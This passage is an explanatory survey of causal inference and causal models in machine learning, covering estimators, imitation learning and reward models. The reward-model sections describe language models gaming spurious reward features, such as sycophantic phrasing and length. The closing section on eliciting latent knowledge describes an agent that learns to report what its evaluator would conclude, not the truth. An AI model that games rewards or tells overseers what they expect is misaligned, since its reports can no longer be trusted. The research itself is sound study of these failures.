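A second approach is to predict the outcomes. Let m(s, t) be a model's predicted survival for severity s and treatment t. The doubly robust estimator starts with these predictions and uses the weights to correct their errors:

(1/n) Σᵢ { Σₜ π(t | sᵢ) m(sᵢ, t) + [π(tᵢ | sᵢ) / b(tᵢ | sᵢ)] (yᵢ − m(sᵢ, tᵢ)) }

The estimate is right, apart from sampling error, if either the weights or the predictions are right. Suppose the hospital wants to estimate the survival rate if it treated everyone, and its outcome model wrongly predicts 63.5% survival for every treated patient. Among the severe cases, 540 of the 900 treated patients survived instead of the predicted 571.5. Dividing the difference by the share treated, 0.9, gives a correction of −31.5/0.9 = −35 survivors. Among the mild cases, 95 of the 100 treated patients survived instead of the predicted 63.5, and the share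 treated was 0.1, so the correction is 31.5/0.1 = 315. The net correction is 280 survivors among 2,000 patients, or 14 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 63.5% to 77.5%.

If the outcome model is right but the weights wrongly assume that doctors treated half of each group, the estimate is still 77.5%, because the prediction errors average zero within each group and the correction is therefore zero. If both the model and the weights are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 63.5%. When both are right, the method is also more precise than weighting alone, with a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 4.7.

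Real records may contain hundreds of variables instead of one, and nobody knows the form of b or m. Flexible machine learning can estimate both. For the policy of treating everyone, the bias from imperfect estimates b̂ and m̂ is the average of

(b − b̂)(m − m̂) / b̂

Because the two errors multiply, the estimate can be accurate even when each model is fairly inaccurate. With 10,000 records, errors of about 0.1 in each model give a product of about 0.01, which is no larger than ordinary sampling error. In 2018, Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues used this property in double machine learning, which fits the models on one part of the data and applies them to another so that overfitting does not distort the estimate.

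Flexible models cannot make up for missing variables or missing overlap. If the hospital's records omit severity, the best possible models are b = 50% and m = 63.5% with treatment or 85% without it. The doubly robust estimate of the effect is −21.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −25 to −18. Two million records would narrow the interval to about a quarter of a point, but it would still be about 34 points away from the true effect of +12.5.

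### Bounds without severity

Without data on severity, the records only show that the effect of treatment is between −60.75 and +39.25 points, as calculated earlier. Bounds of this kind always include zero, so they can never show whether an effect is positive or negative. When treatment and outcome are both yes-or-no, the upper bound is the share of patients who survived with treatment or died without it, and the lower bound is minus the share of all other patients. The two shares add up to 100%, so the range is always 100 points wide.

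A hospital may still have to choose between treating everyone and treating no one. If it wants to minimize its largest possible loss, it will treat no one, because that loss is then 39 points instead of 61. In this example, that choice would lower survival by 12.5 points.

If the hospital is also sure that doctors tended to treat sicker patients, then the treated group would have done no better than the untreated group under the same care. The effect is then at least −21.5 points and at most +39.25.

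### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis measures how much hidden confounding it would take to change a conclusion. Karlsson recounts an early case from the 1950s, when the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated in 1959 that if smokers got lung cancer ten times as often as other people and smoking had no effect, the gene would have to be at least ten times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Most experts found such a gene implausible.

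The same calculation gives weaker evidence of a causal effect in the hospital example. The death rate was 36.5% among treated patients and 15% among the others, a ratio of 2.43. For the treatment to be harmless, some hidden factor would have to be at least 2.43 times as common among treated patients. Severe illness is nine times as common among them (90% versus 10%), so confounding could easily explain the difference.

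A sensitivity model turns this reasoning into a range. In one that Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, the analyst chooses a number Λ and assumes that if the treated and untreated groups had received the same care, neither their chances of survival nor their chances of death would have differed by more than a factor of Λ.

| Λ | Range for the effect, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | −21.5 |
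| 2 | −41.1 to −4.9 |
| 3 | −47.7 to +5.7 |
| 5 | −52.9 to +23.1 |
| No limit | −60.75 to +39.25 |

At Λ = 2, for example, treating the untreated patients would have killed at least 18.25% of them (half of 36.5%), and leaving the treated patients untreated would have killed at most 30% (twice 15%). Even in this best case, treating everyone gives 72.6% survival and treating no one gives 77.5%. The range reaches zero at Λ = 2.43, the same ratio as in Cornfield's calculation. In the full model of the hospital, the true factor is 4.3, because only 8.5% of the untreated patients would have died with treatment. The analyst cannot calculate this factor from the records without severity and has to choose Λ from medical knowledge.

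### Instruments and small trials

An instrument is a variable that affects which treatment people get, has no common cause with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. *Causality and Distribution Shift* (Thams, 2022) describes instruments as a way to learn causal effects despite unobserved confounding.

Suppose a specialist who favours the treatment works on half of the days, chosen at random. On those days doctors treat all severe cases and 20% of mild ones. On other days they treat 80% of severe cases and no mild ones, so the overall totals are the same as before. On the specialist's days 60% of patients are treated and 75.5% survive, compared with 40% and 73% on other days. Dividing the 2.5-point difference in survival by the 20-point difference in treatment gives an estimated effect of 12.5 percentage points, without using any data on severity.

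This estimate applies only to patients whose treatment depends on the specialist, and it requires that nobody loses treatment because of her. In this example, it equals the average effect for all patients because she influences severe and mild cases equally. If she changed decisions only about severe cases, the estimate would be 20 points. The instrument alone narrows the average effect for the whole hospital only to between −49.5 and +30.5 points. The method also magnifies errors, so if the specialist improves survival by one point through better care in general, the estimated effect rises by five points. With 2,000 patients, the standard error is almost 10 points, but more records would bring the estimate closer to the truth, which they would not do for the confounded comparison.

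A small trial would be much more informative. If the hospital randomised 200 patients, half to each arm, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 12 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 12.5 would give a range from about 0 to 25, which is a quarter of the width of the assumption-free bounds and excludes the −21.5 from the records.

Another option is to look for hidden groups in the data. In an example from Sood and Shah, more insulin lowers blood sugar within each of two types of diabetes, but blood sugar appears to rise with insulin dose when the types are pooled, because the type affects both the dose and the response. Under suitable assumptions, a statistical model can recover the two types from the pooled data. This requires richer data, such as repeated measurements, than one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome per patient.

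### Observational estimates against trials

The largest recent comparison with randomized trials gives some idea of how often observational estimates are right. In 2023 the RCT-DUPLICATE project, led by Shirley Wang and Sebastian Schneeweiss, published its attempts to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, the researchers selected patients who would have met its entry criteria, compared those who took the drugs it had tested, and adjusted for recorded characteristics.

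The correlation between the trzial results and the observational estimates was 0.82, and 66% of the estimates fell within the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval. For the 16 trials whose design the claims data could match closely, the correlation was 0.93 and 88% of the estimates fell within the interval. For the other 16, the figures were 0.53 and 50%.

These results are encouraging for questions that the data can match well, but the researchers divided the trials into the two groups only after the main analysis. They had also chosen trials that seemed feasible to reproduce from claims data. Confounding may not explain a disagreement, since the two studies may have measured slightly different treatments or outcomes. The hospital's comparison of treated and untreated patients has no record of severity, which makes it a much less favourable case than most of these.

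### More features, worse driving

Behavioural cloning trains a model on an expert's demonstrations to predict the expert's action from what was observed at the time, then uses the predictions as actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's actions well but fails on the road. A model trained with the dashboard hidden drives well, because it has to rely on what is on the road, such as a pedestrian ahead.

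As a hypothetical example, suppose the driver repeats the previous second's action 95% of the time, and the camera correctly shows whether there is a hazard 90% of the time. If the light shows the previous second's action, it predicts braking better than the camera's view of the hazard does. It is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which happens in 5% of the records. But a car that follows the light and starts with it off will never brake, because once the model drives, the light reflects the model's own actions instead of a person's decisions and no longer carries any information about hazards.

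Collecting more features can therefore reduce performance, even if the model predicts new demonstrations better. De Haan and colleagues point to a driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where some models received the car's recent path and others did not:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
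| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Models for five simpler tasks, including the game Pong, also received the previous action as an input. In Pong, it appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. These models needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as models without it, or never did. The usual check, measuring error on held-out data, could not detect the problem, because the Pong model with the number had the lower error.

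The researchers used experiments to find which features were the true causes. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, so they trained one network that could act using any set. They ran it with different sets and kept the features that went with high scores. On two simple control tasks, the method found the true causes within tens of attempts. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. The method needs features that each describe one thing, and it did worse when the researchers mixed them together. It also requires letting imperfect policies act, which would be unacceptable on a public road.

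*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) studies models that predict what happens after several agents act. When the demonstrations were collected, each agent took the expert action with probability 1 − σ and a random one with probability σ. The random actions provide overlap, because every action then occurs in situations where the expert would never choose it. As σ rose, the models' errors under unfamiliar policies fell, in some tests by up to a factor of about 100.

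A good estimate of the causal graph also helped less than the researchers had expected. Across 1,240 trained models, more accurate graphs were associated with better predictions, but only because random actions improved both. At a fixed σ the association disappeared, and a model without a graph did equally well on the same data. Graphs helped only when agents had a partial view of the scene or the layout changed, and a wrong graph was worse than none. The tasks were small and simulated, but the result suggests that a little randomness in the demonstrations can help more than a better algorithm for analysing them.

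### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A cloned policy can fail even when it uses the right features. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that work on causal confusion implicitly assumes that the cause of the expert's behaviour appears in the observations. If the expert relied on information missing from the records, no choice of features will supply it.

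*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple game to show how learning from an expert's actions can go wrong. One box holds a prize and another holds a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on many such games correctly learns that the expert opens each box half of the time and always finds the prize. When the model plays by itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although its chance of finding one is only 50%.

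The prediction is correct when the expert chooses, because the expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is, but it is wrong when the model chooses, because the model's choice provides no such evidence. The prize's location is a hidden confounder of the expert's choice and the outcome, so the model needs P(prize | do(open box 1)), which is 50%, instead of P(prize | open box 1), which is 100%. In general, a system should update on its observations in the usual way but treat its own past actions as interventions.

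The error can grow over many rounds. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a player has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A noisy expert, who knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss divides the odds that machine 3 is the best by three. But if the model treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, that choice multiplies the odds by six, so they double despite the loss. In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, a model that made this error settled on a wrong machine. When it treated its actions as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

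A version of this problem affects language models, because they learn from text by people who knew things the text does not mention. After a model outputs a guess about what is on a menu, it may continue as if the guess came from somebody who had read the menu. Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be large unless the rest of the conversation makes the hidden facts clear.

One solution is to let the model act during training and have the expert state what she would have done at each step. Recorded demonstrations alone are not enough, even if they contain every possible sequence of actions, because nobody knows how a recorded game would have continued if the model's choice had replaced the expert's. Training on the model's own behaviour can also help. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) used a game in which an agent opens a padlock with a secret code. The model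 first learned from experts who knew the code and entered it correctly on the first try. Further training on its own attempts made it less likely to treat its guesses as evidence of what the code was.

### Spurious features in reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. People compare pairs of answers, and training fits scores r₁ and r₂ so that the probability of preferring the first answer is

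1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 65% of pairs because longer answers are more often complete. A reward model based only on length would score the longer answer higher by log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. This is a reasonable prediction of people's choices among the recorded answers. But a language model trained to raise its score can do so by adding words without making its answers more complete.

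Reward models can learn the wrong features even from large numbers of preference comparisons, as *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes in experiments on three robot tasks. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) relates this problem to the conditions for off-policy evaluation. A user's goals can be a hidden confounder because they can affect both the question the user asks and the answer they prefer. Some combinations of users and answers may also be rare in the data.

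Several corrections from 2025 and 2026 use causal ideas. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) aim for a score that would stay the same if only an irrelevant property of the answer changed. They seldom have two versions of an answer that differ only in length, so they sort answers into groups by length and penalise differences between the groups' score distributions. In one test, they planted a bias by adding "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. A language model trained with an ordinary reward model then used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.67% of test questions. Applying the penalty to all answers together reduced this to 62.64%, and applying it separately to preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 19.78%.

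The penalty makes scores less accurate if longer answers really are better on average, because accurate scores would then differ between the length groups. This may have happened in a test on film reviews, where the version with separate penalties lowered average accuracy from about 74% to about 60%, although the other version raised it to 88%.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) create new comparisons for training a reward model. A language model lists what makes an answer good, such as being factually correct, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of these respects. The researchers also pair existing answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie, so that the reward model learns to ignore style when neither answer is relevant. The method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%.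 It doesn't require anyone to list the spurious features in advance, but it relies on the language model's judgement of which properties matter.

Other methods edit a reward model after it has been trained. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, find neurons whose activity correlates with length, bold text and similar features, and set those neurons to their median values. The changes in accuracy were small. When the better answer was shorter, one model's accuracy rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%, while a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%. However, the penalty lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5% when the better answer was longer.

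Overcorrection is also common. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using short and long versions of correct answers. An older model favoured the long version. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, scored the long version lower and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Removing a single direction from the models' internal activity reduced the length bias, but the tendency to agree with users was harder to remove.

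Reducing one bias can also increase another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a language model with three billion parameters using a reward model and different penalties on length. From no penalty to the largest one, the results changed as follows:

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
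| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate, probably because shorter answers leave out expressions of doubt, which reward models tend to score badly anyway. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so someone who checked only length and that test would have considered the correction a success.

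Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers the true quality, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. This is because training produces a new distribution of answers, which the fixed set may not represent well. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that its correction had succeeded. They recommend training at least two different language models against the corrected reward, or using the reward to select among the models' answers, and then measuring quality, length, confidence and agreement with the user in the resulting answers. Even these tests can only rule out a shift of the bias to the features they measure.

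## Whether capable agents must learn causal models

A driving model that brakes whenever the dashboard light is on works only while a person is driving. An agent that makes good decisions however its surroundings change can't rely on such a shortcut. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

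Richens and Everitt point out that the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows only that some optimal regulator chooses its action as a deterministic function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, such as taking the same action in every state, so the theorem doesn't prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, as people have often claimed.

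### What the theorem claims

An agent's regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own policy. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing its value, adding 2 to it or swapping yes and no. A mixture applies one local intervention with some probability and another the rest of the time. The agent is told which mixture applies and must choose a policy without any practice in the new conditions.

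If the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, then for almost all environments its policies determine a causal model in which each probability P(v | parents of v) is off by at most γ(δ). The model is exact when δ = 0, and for small δ the bound γ(δ) grows in proportion to δ. The model covers every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly, including variables the agent never observes.

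Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with the true causal model can work out the best policy after any such change. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. Learning to adapt therefore requires the same information as learning the causal model.

One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She can't experiment on the patients to find out what has changed. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms she sees. A medical AI that could do the same would need a similarly accurate causal model.

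### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent's best action changes. In the earlier example, a disease affects 10% of people and causes a symptom, which appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. An agent guesses whether a randomly chosen person has the symptom, and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. We know the scoring rule and which two variables are involved, but we see only the agent's guesses.

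1. Make everyone sick. The agent guesses "symptom", which is right 80% of the time.
2. Find an intervention that makes the other guess better, such as removing everyone's symptoms.
3. Apply the first intervention with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. "Symptom" is now right with probability 0.8q and "no symptom" with probability 1 − 0.8q, so the best guess switches at q = 0.625.
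4. Locate the switch by trying many random values of q. If sick people have the symptom with unknown probability p, the guesses are equally good when pq = 1 − pq. So p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 80%.

Repeating the steps with everyone healthy gives 20%, which differs from the first figure, so the disease affects the symptom. We can then leave the disease alone and find where the agent's decision switches between ordinary conditions and an intervention that gives everyone the symptom. This shows that 26% of people ordinarily have the symptom, which is possible only if 10% have the disease. The agent's decisions have revealed the whole causal model, although it never guessed anything about the disease. In larger systems, the proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes.

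An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. If δ is 0.05, the switch can occur anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and the estimate of p is between 76% and 84%. If δ is 0.1, the estimate is between 73% and 89%. Errors of this size can hide weak effects. If the symptom appeared in 55% of the sick and 52% of the healthy, the two ranges would overlap at δ = 0.05, and we would have to leave the arrow out. The method can therefore miss arrows, but it doesn't add false ones.

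Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 random environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other, and a decision between two options. The simulated agent chose at random if the worse option was within its regret bound, and otherwise chose the better one. With a bound of 30% of the difference in the options' expected utility before any intervention, the procedure found the right causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulation shows that the procedure tolerates a fairly careless agent, but not that trained neural networks meet the theorem's conditions, because the researchers calculated the agent's choices instead of training a network.

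### How demanding the conditions are

The main condition is that the agent must do well under every mixture of local interventions, including interventions on variables it can't see. A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions: leave it alone, swap its values, set it to yes, or set it to no. Ten such variables have 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million, and these can be mixed in infinitely many ways. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer interventions has learned part of the causal model, but they don't prove it.

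The objection that this condition assumes the conclusion has some force, since an agent that responds well to every intervention must know what interventions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) later warned interpretability researchers, in *General agents contain world models*, that assuming low regret under interventions is tantamount to assuming a causal model. Still, the theorem shows something that isn't obvious. The agent only has to choose well in one task with one utility function for its choices to reveal how hidden variables affect each other.

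"Almost all" excludes a set of environments with measure zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem. For example, a variable might affect only how much the utility varies, not its average. The best policy would then be the same whatever happened to that variable, so the agent would have no reason to learn about it. Environments close to these exceptions are a problem in practice, as near-cancellations were for the PC algorithm, because an agent can ignore the variable's effect and still have only a small regret.

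The theorem also requires that the best policy depend on conditions in the environment. If one action is always best, an agent can be perfectly robust without learning anything. The theorem covers only changes that can be described as interventions, so it excludes changes in how cases are selected and the introduction of new variables.

Finally, the agent's decision must not affect anything in the environment that affects the utility. Most prediction and classification tasks, such as guessing a symptom, meet this condition, but steering a robot does not.

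### Decisions that change the environment

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. An earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, gives the algorithm and a worked example. In that example, the best action switches at q = 5/7, and the formula from the symptom example then gives a probability of 0.7.

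The workshop version needs stronger assumptions than the original theorem. The agent's policies must be optimal, with no regret. We must also know in advance which variables the decision directly affects, and the mechanisms of those variables. In one example, an AI controls a sprinkler and earns a reward for wet grass, minus a penalty for using water. Its choices would reveal how likely rain is in each month, but we would already have to know how rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. Requiring this knowledge is a large assumption, because the direct effects of an agent's own actions matter most for its decisions. The algorithm's running time also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

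If several agents share an environment, one robust agent can be enough to recover the causal model and then work out the best policies for the others. The method also applies to tasks with many steps, provided the mechanisms stay the same over time. If they change, the recovered model can be wrong. For example, irrigation may have no effect on already saturated soil on two consecutive days in a rainy season, and the algorithm would then return a model in which irrigation never affects soil moisture.

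A causal model can also help an agent that doesn't know what has changed. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) consider an agent that assigns probabilities to both the current state and the possible interventions, and updates them after each observation. They prove that the value of the best plan keeps the mathematical form that standard planning algorithms rely on. So a delivery rover moved to icy streets could in principle plan its route while working out whether the friction or its sensors had changed. The work is purely theoretical and assumes that the agent already has the causal model.

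### Many goals in one environment

Richens and colleagues asked what an agent must learn if its environment stays the same but its goals vary. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would reach a goal with probability 80%, an agent with δ = 0.1 must reach it with probability at least 72%.

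They prove that the agent's policy then determines the probability P of every transition, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

The method again relies on choices between two options. For example, we could offer the agent two ways to succeed: an action works at most k times in 100 attempts, or it works more than k times. If the agent switches from one to the other when k is about 80, the action works about 80% of the time. For a transition with a true probability of 80%, the largest possible errors are:

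| Steps in the longest goals | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 19 points | 57 points |
| 101 | 6 points | 18 points |
| 1,001 | 1.9 points | 5.7 points |

Even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it can sometimes reach goals that take very many steps. But the model can still be badly wrong about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.1%, the bound on the model's error for goals of 1,001 steps and a 10% failure rate is 0.15 percentage points, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible.

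For short-sighted agents, however, which pursue goals only for the next step, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that is.

They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals. The theorem's condition may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least in small environments.

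A model of this kind contains the effects of the agent's actions, but it can leave out how other variables affect one another. Suppose a robot knows that switching on a heater raises both the temperature of a room and the reading on a thermometer. It can reach any goal involving the two without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know this only if the environment changes, such as when someone puts ice on the thermometer. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals.

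Both theorems show that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan or that anyone could find one by inspecting the network.

### What the training data must contain

The theorems describe an agent that is already robust and don't show how to train one. Richens and Everitt write that an agent can't learn a causal model, and so can't generalise, if the model can't be identified from its training data.

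In the symptom example, suppose two agents learn from the same records of who has the disease and who has the symptom. One assumes that the disease causes the symptom, and the other assumes the reverse. No amount of data from ordinary conditions would show which agent to trust. Under those conditions, both guess "no symptom" and are right 74% of the time. If an intervention gives everyone the disease, the first agent switches to "symptom" and is right 80% of the time. The second expects the intervention to have no effect on symptoms, so it keeps guessing "no symptom" and is right only 20% of the time.

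The theorem therefore implies that limits on causal discovery also apply to all learning algorithms, including those not framed in terms of causes. If the data and assumptions do not determine the direction of an arrow, no algorithm can guarantee low regret under every intervention. Data from new conditions can help, as in the earlier epidemic. An agent that knows the epidemic directly affected only the disease can find the arrow's direction by counting symptoms, without new diagnoses.

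Random actions can also supply the missing information. Richens and colleagues trained their agents on records of random actions, which are in effect a long randomised experiment. Ghosh and colleagues added random actions to their demonstrations to supply the same kind of information. In their example, a self-driving car that learns from ordinary traffic may learn to accelerate when the car beside it moves instead of when the light turns green. If drivers always behave perfectly, the two signals coincide, and no analysis of the data can show which one the drivers respond to.

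### Learning to experiment from text

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they don't choose what they observe. But the text isn't purely observational data, because it includes reports of randomised trials, laboratory notes, and programmers' accounts of what happened when they changed a line of code. A model could learn the effect of a drug from trial reports even though hospital records alone would not identify it. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because the reports contain information from interventions.

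*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that passive data can also teach a strategy for finding new causal facts. Suppose a model is trained on many records of an expert with an unfamiliar control panel. The expert moves each lever in turn, notes which one affects the light, and then uses that lever. A model that imitates this procedure can apply it to a new panel and discover a connection that never appeared in its training data, but only if it can move the levers itself.

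In one set of experiments, agents trained only by imitation found and used causal links that the researchers had left out of the training data. In a more complex environment, the agents also needed explanations in words. A language model could also learn a strategy for experimenting from a few worked examples in its prompt, provided the examples included explanations.

Whether a model can learn cause and effect by imitating people depends on what those people knew. An expert who already knows which lever works won't test the others, and a model that imitates her will pick a lever and treat its own choice as evidence that the lever works. Records of people who had to find the working lever themselves are more useful.

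Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) make the opposing case in *Causal Parrots*. People write down causal facts, such as "altitude affects temperature", and a language model can learn which words go together in these statements. It can then repeat these facts without being able to work out similar ones. On this view, a model may answer causal questions correctly only because the answers were already in its training text.

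The two arguments are compatible, since a model could recite some facts and work out others. Recited facts can also supply outside knowledge that observational data can't, such as the direction of an arrow. They are less help with a particular hospital's habits or a new company's customers, which nobody has written about.

### Tests of language models

Tests that give a model the names of real variables can't easily separate the two explanations. Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 picked the right direction for 97% of a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, using only the variables' names. They also found signs that the model had memorised part of the dataset. The discovery algorithms do a different task, using only the numbers, so one can't compare their scores directly with GPT-4's.

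Replacing the variable names with letters removes most of what a model could recite. In Corr2Cause, a test that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, a model is given a description of which variables are correlated or independent and judges whether a causal claim follows. This is the PC algorithm's reasoning expressed in words. The 17 models they tested did little better than chance. Further training on such questions raised the scores, but most of the gains disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or rephrased the questions.

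Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek's reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length, on the same questions. These models did much better than earlier ones, and dividing the problem into stages improved the results further. A model that can run code could also pass the stated independences to a discovery program. A perfect score would still show only that the model draws the right conclusions from the independences it receives.

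Choosing experiments is closer to what a decision-maker does. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a task from developmental psychology in which certain objects make a machine light up. A language model decides which objects to place on the machine and then says which ones matter. Models usually succeeded when any one of these objects was enough, but struggled when the machine needed two together, even when the evidence was equally good. Adults have a similar bias. The models' bias shrank when they had to list possible rules and discard those the results contradicted.

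These scores all come from models from 2025 or earlier, and language models have improved too much since then for the scores to describe current ones. The test designs are still useful, especially when they use unfamiliar variables and let the model choose its own experiments, because success is then harder to attribute to reciting memorized text.

Richens and Everitt also cite a different kind of evidence, from inside a neural network. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model learned a representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards outside the training data. The representation resembles a causal model, but Othello is an easy case because the moves completely determine the board, leaving no hidden causes.

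### A causal model does not fix the goal

If capable agents have accurate causal models, people may want to ask them about things they can't observe themselves. Training an AI system to report honestly what it believes about such things is known as eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use Richens and Everitt's theorem to analyse this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

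An answer is truthful here if it is correct, and honest if it is the agent's own best guess. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, the referee's honest answers will sometimes be false. But if an agent's observations are enough to settle the question, its causal model approaches the true one as it becomes more capable, and beyond some level of capability its best guess is always correct. Its honest answers are then the same as the truthful ones, which suggests that developers could train for honesty by rewarding correct answers.

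This may not work, because the theorem takes the agent's goal as given. Suppose developers train an agent to say whether computer code is correct, using only code that a human engineer can judge reliably. The agent could learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would conclude. The two policies give the same answers throughout training and differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. An agent that predicts the engineer's verdict can still have a perfectly accurate model of both the code and the engineer.

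Friedl and colleagues prove that this risk remains even if every evaluation during training is correct, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes under some other conditions and the training method does not favor some equally capable agents over others. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them, every agent that is fully capable at the training task will be dishonest.

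The first result shows that a dishonest agent is possible, but not how likely it is. Both results rely on the conditions of the original theorem or similar idealisations, and assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. They also concern training methods that depend only on the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest researching methods that use evidence from inside the network, which might distinguish two agents that give identical answers during training.
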